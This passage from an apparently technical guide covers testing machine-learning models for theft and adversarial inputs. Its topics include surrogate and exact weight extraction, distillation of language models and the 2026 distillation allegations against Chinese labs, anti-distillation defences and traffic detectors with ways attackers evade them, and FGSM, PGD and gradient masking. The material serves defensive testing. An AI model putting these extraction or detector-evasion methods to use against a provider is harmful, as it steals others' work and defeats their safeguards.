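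Actively selecting queries helps more with some models than with others. Tramèr and colleagues tested it using only the models' decisions. It was the most efficient of their training methods against linear models, where about 827 queries gave over 99% agreement. Against small neural networks it was hardly better than random querying, and 99.2% agreement on test cases took about 108,000 queries per model.

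Jagielski and colleagues tested this method on a large image classifier with 193 million parameters, which its owner had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The attacker had 1.3 million public pictures in 1,000 categories and submitted either a tenth or all of them to the classifier. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network on the labels supplied with the public pictures, without using the classifier. The figures are the share of test pictures whose correct category was among the model's five best guesses.

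| Pictures used | Trained on public labels | Trained on the target's answers |
|---|---|---|
| About 130,000 | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| About 1.3 million | 93.7% | 94.3% |

The second column shows that a copy scoring 94.3% is a less serious theft than it sounds, because more than a million queries improved on a free alternative by only about half a point. The model's answers would be worth more to an attacker with unlabelled pictures, who would otherwise have to pay people to label them.

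Unlabelled data can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. In a second experiment, Jagielski and colleagues used a training method that guesses labels for the pictures the attacker hasn't submitted. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, 250 queries produced a copy with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 53.4% when they trained only on the 250 answers. The target's accuracy was 95.8%. But this attacker had all 50,000 of the target's training pictures, missing only the labels, and could probably have done about as well by labelling 250 of them by hand, which could be done in an hour.

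These results are from 2016 and 2019, and today's training methods may need fewer queries. Copying a language model follows the same principle, with generated text in place of scores.

Training on a model's answers rarely gives a perfect copy, partly because training is random. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained surrogates on the same answers from a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The surrogates agreed with the target on 93.4% of test pictures, and on only 93.7% when they started from the target's random weights and saw the data in the same order. Agreement on pictures of random noise was about 60%. They conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training set couldn't exceed roughly 93.4%. That limit applies only to this network and this fixed set of queries; Tramèr and colleagues reached 99.2% on smaller networks.

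### Recovering a neural network exactly

An attack that solves for the weights directly avoids this randomness. It relies on ReLU, a common type of neuron that outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. As an attacker moves an input along a straight line, the network's output follows straight segments that meet at corners, where one neuron switches on or off. At a corner, the attacker measures how much the slope changes along each input coordinate. These changes are proportional to the neuron's weights, so they reveal the weights up to a common scale. With a few extra queries, the attacker can find which side of the corner the neuron is active on.

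Jagielski and colleagues used this method on networks with a single layer of such neurons. For a network with 12,500 parameters, about 150,000 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on all 10,000 test digits. When the network had 100,000 parameters, the copy made with 1.2 million queries disagreed with it on two. The attack needs the network's raw outputs to about 16 significant digits, and they acknowledge that rounding or hiding those outputs defeats it.

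Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extended the idea to any number of layers in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). Their attack solves the first layer, treats its outputs as the new inputs, and repeats. Cryptographers have since improved it considerably, because a network of alternating linear and nonlinear steps resembles a cipher with the weights as its secret key. Nearly all of this work assumes that the attacker knows the number of layers and their widths. Shen, Chen and colleagues removed that assumption in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) by guessing each layer's width and checking for patterns that appear only when the guess is right, though their attack still needs the network's raw outputs.

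The harder case is an interface that returns only a label. A 2025 attack by Carlini and colleagues was supposed to need a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a gap in the argument. The attack recovers a neuron's weights from the corner where the neuron switches on or off, but some neurons in trained networks are almost always on. The number of queries needed to find such a neuron's corner can grow exponentially with depth. The attacker can't ignore the neuron, because its output affects every later layer. Ito, Miura and Todo proposed recovering its weights indirectly, from corners in the next layer.

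In September 2026 the same group (Ito, Miura and Todo) reported what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep networks, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They copied networks with four or six layers of 16 neurons, which classify small pictures of digits or clothing, and recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1% of random inputs. The copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but the agreement on real pictures could be different.

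The smaller networks took about 5 billion queries and the larger ones about 106 billion. At 1,000 queries a second, 5 billion takes about two months. The attacker must also know the architecture and be able to submit any numbers. A form that accepts only plausible incomes wouldn't allow that.

Progress on other network designs varies. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists label-only attacks on one family of image networks, but calls the problem open for networks with max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest value in each patch. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues studied a variant of the ReLU neuron, but their recovery used the target's gradients, internal values and parameters, which outsiders don't have. They also explain why matching predictions don't show that an attacker has found the parameters.

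For now, an owner whose neural network returns unrounded raw outputs should include exact recovery in the test. An owner whose network returns only labels can mostly leave it out, because the queries would cost far more than the model. The hypothetical lender can leave it out too, because its model uses boosted trees, which have no neurons.

### Measuring fidelity against queries and price

To pass, the loan model must keep the broker's surrogate below 95% agreement after 10,000 queries. The tester measures smaller budgets too, and builds a curve:

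1. Gather the inputs the broker would have: several thousand client files, plus altered versions of them. Submit them to the test copy and save the scores to four decimals.
2. Train surrogates on 100, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 answers. At each count, try several model types, random and active selection, and a few random seeds.
3. Choose the best surrogate at each count using some of the purchased answers. The 5,000 recent applications must play no part in this choice.
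4. Set the surrogate's approval limit so that it approves the same share of applicants as the target, then compare decisions on the 5,000 recent applications.
5. Repeat the comparison on the applications that the target scored between 0.15 and 0.25, where a small error changes the decision.
6. Train at least one model without any of the target's answers, for example on public loan data, and score it in the same way.

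Some of the agreement is due to chance. If two models each approve 80% of applicants and have nothing else in common, they will both approve 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both decline 4% (0.2 × 0.2), which already makes 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining distance to full agreement a model has covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

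For a surrogate with 92% agreement, kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.75. A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical decisions. The invented results are:

| Model compared with the target | Queries | Price | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement for scores of 0.15 to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everybody | 0 | – | 80% | 0 | 50% |
| Trained on public loan data | 0 | – | 87% | 0.59 | 55% |
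| Old logistic regression | 0 | – | 91% | 0.72 | 60% |
| Surrogate | 100 | $50 | 86% | 0.56 | 54% |
| Surrogate | 1,000 | $500 | 92% | 0.75 | 62% |
| Surrogate | 3,000 | $1,500 | 94% | 0.81 | 67% |
| Surrogate | 10,000 | $5,000 | 96% | 0.88 | 73% |

The loan model fails the test, because 96% is above the mark of 95%. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, since the 95% confidence interval with 5,000 applications runs from about 95.5% to 96.5%. The curve shows that the broker reaches 92% with the first 1,000 queries and gains only four points from the next 9,000. Cutting his allowance from 10,000 queries to 3,000 would let the model pass the test, but his copy would be nearly as good.

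The surrogate trained on 100 queries agrees with the target less often than the model trained on public data, so a broker who can afford only 100 queries would do better to use public data. If the lender once offered its old logistic regression through the same API, anyone who spent $10.50 querying it already has a model that matches 91% of the new model's decisions.

Even the best surrogate agrees with the target much less often near the approval limit, which matters to a fraudster who needs to know whether one particular application will get through. He may still be able to use the surrogate to alter applications so that they are approved. Tramèr and colleagues describe an attack on image classifiers in which copies with only about 80% agreement were good enough to prepare adversarial examples that often fooled the target. The tester has to measure separately how often this works, by using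 the surrogate to build altered applications and submitting them to the test copy.

### When a copy does harm

To judge theft, the tester has to measure the surrogate's accuracy as well as its fidelity to the target. The lender knows which of the 20,000 held-back loans defaulted, so the tester can compare how well the surrogate, the target and the public-data model predict those defaults. Suppose 5% of the lender's 20,000 training loans defaulted at an average loss of $3,000, so that collecting the data cost the lender $3 million in defaults. If a $5,000 surrogate predicts defaults almost as well as the target and clearly better than the public-data model, the rival has gained something valuable at the lender's expense. If the public-data model predicts them as well as the surrogate does, the rival had no reason to pay for the queries.

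A copy can also harm people in the training data. Some models, such as kernel logistic regression, store training records as part of their parameters. When Tramèr and colleagues extracted one that classified handwritten digits, they recovered recognisable versions of its training images. They also copied a face-recognition model from which an earlier attack could reconstruct people's faces. Reconstructing the faces of all 40 people in the data through the interface would have taken about 800,000 queries. Copying the model took 41,216, and the reconstruction then ran on the copy with no further queries to the original. An owner of such a model should treat easy extraction as a privacy problem even if the model has no commercial value.

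A model isn't worth protecting from theft if anyone can use public data to build one that makes nearly the same decisions. Restricting the interface then inconveniences customers and protects little. It won't stop fraud either, because a fraudster can practise on the public-data model without querying the lender's.

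## Copying language models by distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A language model can answer a query with several hundred words, whereas the invented loan model returns one number, so each query can give a copier much more training material. Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model trained on them the student.

### How answers pass on a skill

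The attacker sends prompts to the teacher, stores the responses and adjusts the student until it gives each token of those responses a higher probability. For a prompt *q* and a response with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces the loss

−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the student's probability. A response of 500 tokens gives the student 500 predictions to correct. The two models can differ in size and design, because only text passes between them. The student is usually an openly published model with a good command of language, so the responses only have to teach it particular skills, such as splitting a programming job into steps.

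Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model can learn more from this transcript than from the answer alone. If the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", the answer, 408, gives the student a token or two to learn and no method. A transcript that works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them, contains steps the student can reuse with other numbers.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls these transcripts the most valuable kind of data for distillers. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, but other providers behave as if they agree. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google's Gemini quickly went from showing its reasoning to hiding it. Anthropic's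 help pages say that on newer Claude models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it in later requests.

### Recovering the final layer

Distillation copies a teacher model's behaviour but does not reveal its parameters. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did recover parameters from commercial models through their interfaces.

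Their attack uses the last step of the computation. The model has by then reduced the prompt to a list of *d* numbers, **h**, and multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get a raw score for every token in its vocabulary:

**z** = *W***h**.

In OpenAI's ada model, *d* was 1,024 and the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. Every list of 50,000 scores is therefore a weighted mix of the same 1,024 columns of *W*. An attacker who collects the scores for 2,000 different prompts finds that only 1,024 of the lists are independent, and that the rest are mixtures of those. This count, the rank of the collected table, equals *d*. The independent lists also span the same space as the columns of *W*, so a standard matrix factorisation recovers *W* up to an unknown *d* × *d* matrix, which can't be determined from the scores.

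No interface returned all 50,000 scores. OpenAI's returned the probabilities of a few top tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers combined these two features to work out the other scores. They recovered the final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under 20 dollars. They also found the value of *d* for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost under 2,000 dollars. OpenAI had approved the extraction, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. One remedy in the paper is to refuse any request that uses both features at once.

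The method recovers only the final layer, because the earlier steps aren't simple multiplications, and that layer can't be used alone to answer questions. An owner whose interface returns token probabilities, or lets users raise or lower the likelihood of chosen tokens, should still test for the attack, which costs very little. Hiding the probabilities is not enough if users can still adjust tokens, because some versions of the attack by Carlini and colleagues need only the model's top token, though they require more queries.

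### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Skills that Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
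| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says that in some of these exchanges, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric rather than supply text to imitate. Such grades can steer reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that score well.

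Anthropic says it identified DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax with high confidence from network addresses, the data attached to requests and, in some cases, observations by other firms. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed.

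OpenAI wrote in the same month to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Toner (2026) cited that letter, alongside reports from Google and Anthropic, in testimony to the Senate in April. OpenAI had made a similar accusation earlier, around the release of DeepSeek's R1 model. According to Interconnects, it alleged that DeepSeek had extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI's interface.

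In September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on such copying, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. It accuses the six of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious traffic, share intelligence and subtly alter their models' responses when they suspect distillation.

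The advisory's lists of copied models contain mistakes or are at least badly labelled. It says DeepSeek copied models to train R1 and V3 from late 2024 to mid-2025, and it dates R1 to early 2025. But the list for that period includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. DeepSeek may have used these models to train later versions of R1 or V3, but that would not explain the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose parameters OpenAI published for anyone to use. These problems don't refute the general accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists for which model was copied when.

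Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, adds that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and that its safety system has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, some developers had to update their software, and Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September.

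The 90 to 99% figure is Anthropic's own measure of reasoning extracted on its own platform. A provider can count only the extraction it recognises, so the amount it counts would also fall if distillers had moved to traffic it doesn't recognise. Some of the copying may also have moved elsewhere. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic claims that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, switched to an older Claude model and another laboratory's model when the safeguards spoiled its results. Anthropic also admits that it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences.

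### Ordinary practice, and what nobody outside can check

The Straits Times reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and neither CNN Chile nor The Tribune includes a reply from any of the accused. The request logs are private, so outsiders can't verify the number of exchanges or who was behind them.

Distillation itself is uncontroversial. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", which laboratories use to make cheaper versions of their own models, and the advisory says much the same. Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins. The specific complaints are about fraudulent accounts, breaches of the terms of service and access from countries where the provider doesn't sell, all of which are easier to establish than theft. A LawAI commentary argues that a trade-secret claim is hard to make because anyone with an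 account can get ordinary outputs. Its author thinks the best argument for such a claim is that mass distillers go to unusual lengths, such as coordinating many accounts, and so learn more than an ordinary customer could.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much the copying contributed before they restrict models. At a hypothetical 2,000 tokens per exchange, the 150,000 exchanges alleged against DeepSeek would total 300 million tokens, and the 13 million alleged against MiniMax would total 26 billion. Developers pre-train large models on trillions of tokens, so the harvested text couldn't have replaced pre-training. It could still matter a great deal in the later stages, when developers teach particular skills with much smaller datasets. Measuring the effect would mean training the same model with and without the harvested data,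 and only the accused companies could do that with their own models.

### Six attacks and ten defences

Researchers can at least run the comparison on open models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, published in October, tested six published attacks. The teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and every student started from a Llama model with 8 billion. The attackers saw only text. The researchers measured each student's average accuracy on six public tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They also scored how closely its answers to 3,000 other prompts resembled the teacher's, on a scale where 1 means the same and 0 is roughly the level of unrelated text. They ran four of the attacks with three different numbers of queries:

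| Attack | Training material | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | Similarity, 100 queries | Similarity, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Full responses | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.139 |
| SODA | The teacher's response, marked as better than the student's own | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | Only the answer taken from each response | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | −0.009 |
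| QEDKS | Full responses to generated questions and follow-ups | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.350 |

Increasing the number of queries a hundredfold raised the score of SODA's student by 0.6 points and left the other students slightly or clearly worse. This doesn't show that distillation is harmless. Liu and colleagues give no score for the student before training, so their tables don't show whether the first 100 responses improved it. It had already been trained to follow instructions and may have had little room to improve on these tests. With 10,000 responses, nearly half of the four-word sequences in the SeqKD student's answers were repeats, up from 12%, which looks more like a training problem than a limit on distillation. The largest run was also about 1,600 times smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges.

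The maths results slightly support the value of worked steps. After 1,000 queries, the student trained on bare answers did as well on average as the one trained on full responses, but it got 77.5% of school maths problems right, compared with 84.8% for the other student.

The researchers tested the ten defences with a different teacher and student, both from the Qwen family, and 1,000 queries. Three of the defences alter the teacher's responses to make them worse training material. The largest single effect was a 3.5-point drop in the QEDKS student's accuracy, from 63.3% to 59.8%. The same defence lowered the SeqKD student's accuracy by 0.8 points and raised the SODA student's by 0.6. Another defence lowered accuracy in all three attacks, but by less than a point each time.

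Three more defences hide a statistical mark in the responses that the owner can later detect in a student. The mark mostly did not survive training. One detector gave the QEDKS student a *p*-value of about 0.00000003, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of copying, but it gave almost the same value to a matching student trained on unmarked responses. An owner who looked only at the first result would have wrongly concluded that the student carried the mark and accused someone of copying.

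A seventh defence compares a suspect's answers with the teacher's on 508 test questions. It ranked copies above other models less often than chance would, with an AUC of 0.167. A Qwen model scored highest. It hadn't been distilled from the teacher in the experiment, but it came from the same developer, so some agreement was to be expected. The AUC is very rough because the test included only three copies and four other models.

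Attackers who adapted to the hidden marks weakened one of them. Their students lost between 0.1 and 11.4 points of accuracy across the three marking methods, and gave answers much less like the teacher's. There was little of the marks to remove, so this is weak evidence of how well a stronger mark would survive.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against distillers who use many accounts. Language models choose each token partly at random. The defence keeps each account's answers as random as before, but uses the same random numbers for similar questions from different accounts. In the simplest case, 50 accounts making 1,000 queries each all collect the same 1,000 answers. The bound on the student model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of different answers, so it is about seven times as large as it would be with 50,000.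 The full scheme's effect depends on how similar the accounts' questions are, so a distiller who asked each question only once would probably lose much less.

### Spotting a distiller in the traffic

The remaining three defences in the benchmark look only at incoming queries. One of them, by Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, had looked very good in June. It doesn't try to judge a single query, because a distiller's question about heart disease may be the same as a student nurse's. Instead it collects a window of 1,500 queries, turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the window with past traffic from ordinary customers. The comparison uses a function *k* that is close to 1 for two similar queries and close to 0 for unrelated ones:

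MMD² = average *k* within the window + average *k* within past traffic − 2 × average *k* between the two.

If both groups cover the same subjects in the same proportions, the result is near zero. The owner sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of ordinary traffic with each other, which requires no examples of attacks.

Across 14 pairs of attack and ordinary datasets, the detector raised a false alarm on 0.3% of ordinary windows. It caught every window made up entirely of attack queries, 93.7% of windows with one attack query in ten, and 59.0% of windows with one in twenty. The best competing detector at the one-in-twenty level caught 70.5%, but raised false alarms on 14.2% of ordinary windows.

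In the October benchmark, the same method caught all of the QEDKS batches and none of the SeqKD ones. The batches were smaller, at 50 queries each, but the source of the queries probably matters more. QEDKS had generated its thousand queries from three starting questions, while SeqKD drew on a pool that was 80% real users' prompts. In the June tests, attack queries often came from an obviously different source, such as encyclopedia text when the normal queries were film reviews. Part of the detector's success there may therefore have come from telling two datasets apart, the same flaw that spoiled many membership benchmarks for language models.

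The benchmark provides little evidence about false alarms because each detector was tested on only four ordinary batches. Even a detector that raised no alarms on those four could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 50%.

The June detector also relies on clean records of past traffic. When 1% of the reference queries came from attackers, detection of windows with one attack query in twenty fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% contamination, the detector flagged 62.7% of ordinary windows and almost none of those with attack queries at that rate. A provider that has unknowingly served distillers for a year could easily have contaminated records.

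Liu, Guo and Dong tested two options for attackers who take the detector into account, using one dataset. Detection at the one-in-twenty level fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%, but stayed at 100% from one in ten upwards. The resulting copies were about nine points less accurate. The researchers call this test representative rather than exhaustive, and a determined attacker would have more options.

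### Two measurements before release

An owner doesn't need to settle who copied whom to find out how much a model's responses are worth to a copier. Suppose the invented lender is about to release the assistant that it fine-tuned on its loan officers' case notes. The tester writes 1,000 questions about loan cases, keeps them out of all training, and scores a small open model on them. He then trains fresh copies of that model on the assistant's responses to other questions. As a control, he trains further copies on a free public model's responses to the same questions. The invented results are:

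| Responses used for training | None | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free public model | 52% | 58% | 63% |
| Assistant, final answers only | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Assistant, answers with reasoning | 52% | 66% | 78% |

The first thousand responses with reasoning raise the student's score by 14 points, but the student could have gained 6 of those without the assistant. The assistant therefore contributes 8 points for the first thousand responses and an average of about 1.5 points per thousand over all 10,000. Without the reasoning, the assistant contributes 3 points for the first thousand, which could be chance with only 1,000 test questions. The tester should repeat each run with several random seeds and more than one student model, since a student that already does well has little room to improve.

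The other measurement is how often the detector flags ordinary customers. If it raises no alarm on *n* ordinary windows, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3/*n*, so showing a rate under 0.3% takes about 1,000 windows. At 1,500 queries per window, that is 1.5 million queries, or 50 days of traffic for an assistant that gets 30,000 a day. Before release, the lender has only the records of a pilot or an earlier product, and it has to check those for distillers first. It should also check which customers trigger the false alarms. A broker who sends hundreds of similar questions about his clients may set off the detector every week while no one else ever does, and the average rate would not show this.

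The tester can then mix the questions he used to train the student with ordinary traffic, send them through the detector, and count how many responses to those questions he collects before the first alarm. If the detector waits for a full window of 1,500 queries, someone who sends all of them himself will collect the first thousand responses before it can raise an alarm. In this example, those thousand responses provide more than half of the gain.

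## Testing for inputs built to cause errors

A surrogate gives an attacker somewhere to practise, but he still needs a way to find inputs that fool it. The usual way is a search. He starts from a real input, considers the changes he is able to make, and looks for the one that does the most damage. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a maximisation:

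max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), over all δ in *S*.

Here *x* is the input, *y* the right answer, θ the model's parameters and *L* its loss. The set *S*, the perturbation budget, contains every change δ that the test allows. For images, testers usually let each pixel value change by up to a small amount ε.

If the search finds a change that makes the model err, the input is vulnerable. The input may still be vulnerable when the search finds none, because a better search might succeed. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy.

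The formula assumes that the right answer stays the same after the change. For example, a handwritten 3 with faint grey specks is still a 3. On a loan form, the right answer depends on the borrower's actual finances, so changing what she types doesn't change it. She also wants one particular error, a wrongful approval, so the tester looks for the altered application with the lowest predicted risk.

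Constructed text can mislead language models too.

### The linear case

For a linear model, the worst change follows from a few lines of algebra. The score is **w** · **x** + *b*, and after a change δ it becomes

**w** · (**x** + δ) + *b* = (**w** · **x** + *b*) + **w** · δ.

Suppose each feature may move by at most ε. Feature *i* then adds at most ε|*w*ᵢ| to the score, and it adds exactly that much if it moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The largest possible movement of the score is

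ε (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

Take three features of the loan model's predecessor, the logistic regression, and measure each in standard deviations. With ε = 0.2, an applicant can lower her log-odds of default as follows:

| Feature | Weight | Change | Effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 0.8 | −0.2 (8,000 less) | −0.16 |
| Income | −0.5 | +0.2 (4,000 more) | −0.10 |
| Size of the loan | 0.3 | −0.2 (2,000 less) | −0.06 |
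| Total | | | −0.32 |

An applicant with a 0.234 probability of default is 0.2 above the approval limit on the log-odds scale. The three changes together lower her probability to 0.18, and the lender approves the loan. But if the lender reads her debt from a credit file, she can't change that feature. The other two changes lower her log-odds by only 0.16, which brings her probability to 0.207, and the lender still refuses the loan.

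The most the score can move grows with the number of features. If *n* weights have an average size of *m*, the bound is ε*mn*. Random changes of the same size partly cancel out, and typically move the score by only about ε*m*√*n* if the weights are of similar size. The worst change then moves the score about √*n* times as far as a random one. That is 4.5 times for the 20 loan features, but 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. A tester who only adds random noise to photographs will therefore learn almost nothing about how the model behaves under attack.

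Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this bound and tested it on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits. It rose to 99% when they changed the value of every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction made an error more likely. People can still read digits altered that much.

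They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, since they behave almost linearly around each input. This explanation is popular but disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's behaviour is less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. A tester doesn't need to settle this question, because the attack works on deep networks either way.

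### Following the gradient

A neural network doesn't have one weight per input value, but for small changes its gradient does the same job. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(θ, *x*, *y*)).

The attacker computes how the network's loss changes with each input value, then shifts every value by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.25, the attack made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

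A single large step is often not the best one, because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and checks the direction again after each. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives typical settings, which he used on small pictures of clothing:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
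2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a quarter of ε in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put back any value that has left the budget. If a pixel started at 0.50 and ε is 0.10, a step that takes it to 0.61 ends at 0.60.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 20 moves.
6. Run the whole attack again from other random points, three restarts in all, and count the picture as an error if any run succeeds.

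To check whether PGD's starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points for each of several pictures and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their network for CIFAR-10 photographs kept 46% accuracy under PGD. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists a network from their paper at 44.04% after stronger attacks, so the original estimate was only about two points too high.

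A tester should plot the loss against the number of attack steps. If the loss is still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps. In Durgule's tests the loss levelled off before step 20. A smooth curve does not show that a model is robust, because he found similar average curves for defended networks with quite different robust accuracies.

### Searching without gradients

An outsider who sees the model's scores can estimate the gradient. For each input value, he changes that value slightly, queries the model again and divides the change in the score by the change in the input. One estimate takes 21 queries for the loan model's 20 features, but 150,529 for the photograph. Attackers on image models therefore often use random search, in which they try a random change to part of the picture and keep it if the score moves in the right direction.

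Random search also suits boosted trees, which give no usable gradient. Adding 50 to an applicant's income usually leaves the loan model's score unchanged, so the broker would have to try changes of about 1,000.

Label-only search needs an input that already gets the answer the attacker wants. The broker could take an approved client's file and a declined one, and submit a file halfway between them. If the lender approves it, he next tries a point closer to the declined file, and otherwise a point closer to the approved one. Each query halves the gap that contains the boundary between approval and refusal, so after ten queries the gap is less than a thousandth of its original size. He then tries small moves along the boundary and keeps those that bring him nearer to the declined application. The whole search can take hundreds of queries for one client.

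In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the input on a surrogate model. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate on a remote model's answers, used the surrogate's gradients to build adversarial examples, and sent them to the remote model.

Inputs built on another model and transferred to the target usually cause fewer errors than inputs built on the target itself. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 64% accurate against transfer attacks, but only 46% accurate against PGD with full access to the network. An owner who tested only with transfer attacks would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by 18 percentage points.

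### When gradients mislead the tester

Gradient attacks can fail on a model that is still vulnerable to adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose an image classifier rounds its confidence to one decimal place. Tiny changes in the picture usually don't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM leaves the picture unchanged. But every input that fooled the classifier before the rounding still fools it.

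Masking can also happen by accident. If a network is extremely confident, the computer may round the network's probability for the right answer to exactly 1, which makes both the loss and the gradient zero. If a defence randomly changes each input, the gradient changes direction with every query.

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues described masking as a general failure in research on defences. According to Talluri, they broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The problem has persisted. Talluri cites work from 2025 that found that TRADES, a well-established method for training robust networks, masks gradients under some training settings. Other researchers re-examined defences that use an image generator to clean up a picture before classifying it. These defences had looked strong because the original testers computed the gradients incorrectly and sampled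 too few of the random cleanings. When the researchers corrected both errors, the defences' robustness collapsed.

Transferred inputs can reveal masking. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples and then attacked it. FGSM with the network's own gradients caused errors on 17.9% of digits, while inputs transferred from an undefended network caused errors on 19.6%. An attacker with full access could also have submitted the transferred inputs, so the white-box figure was too low. That difference is small, but RobustBench lists a network whose accuracy was 71.28% under the standard attacks and 64.20% after testers added inputs transferred from the network it was based on.

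### AutoAttack's four components

AutoAttack reduces the risk of masking by combining attacks that fail in different ways. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, list its components:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes. It tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, which for a classifier is the log loss.
- APGD-DLR uses the same steps with a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio, which still gives a gradient when the network is extremely confident.
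- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes.
- Square changes square patches of the picture at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the scores, so masked gradients can't mislead it.

The difference-of-logits ratio works on the raw scores *z* that the network turns into probabilities:

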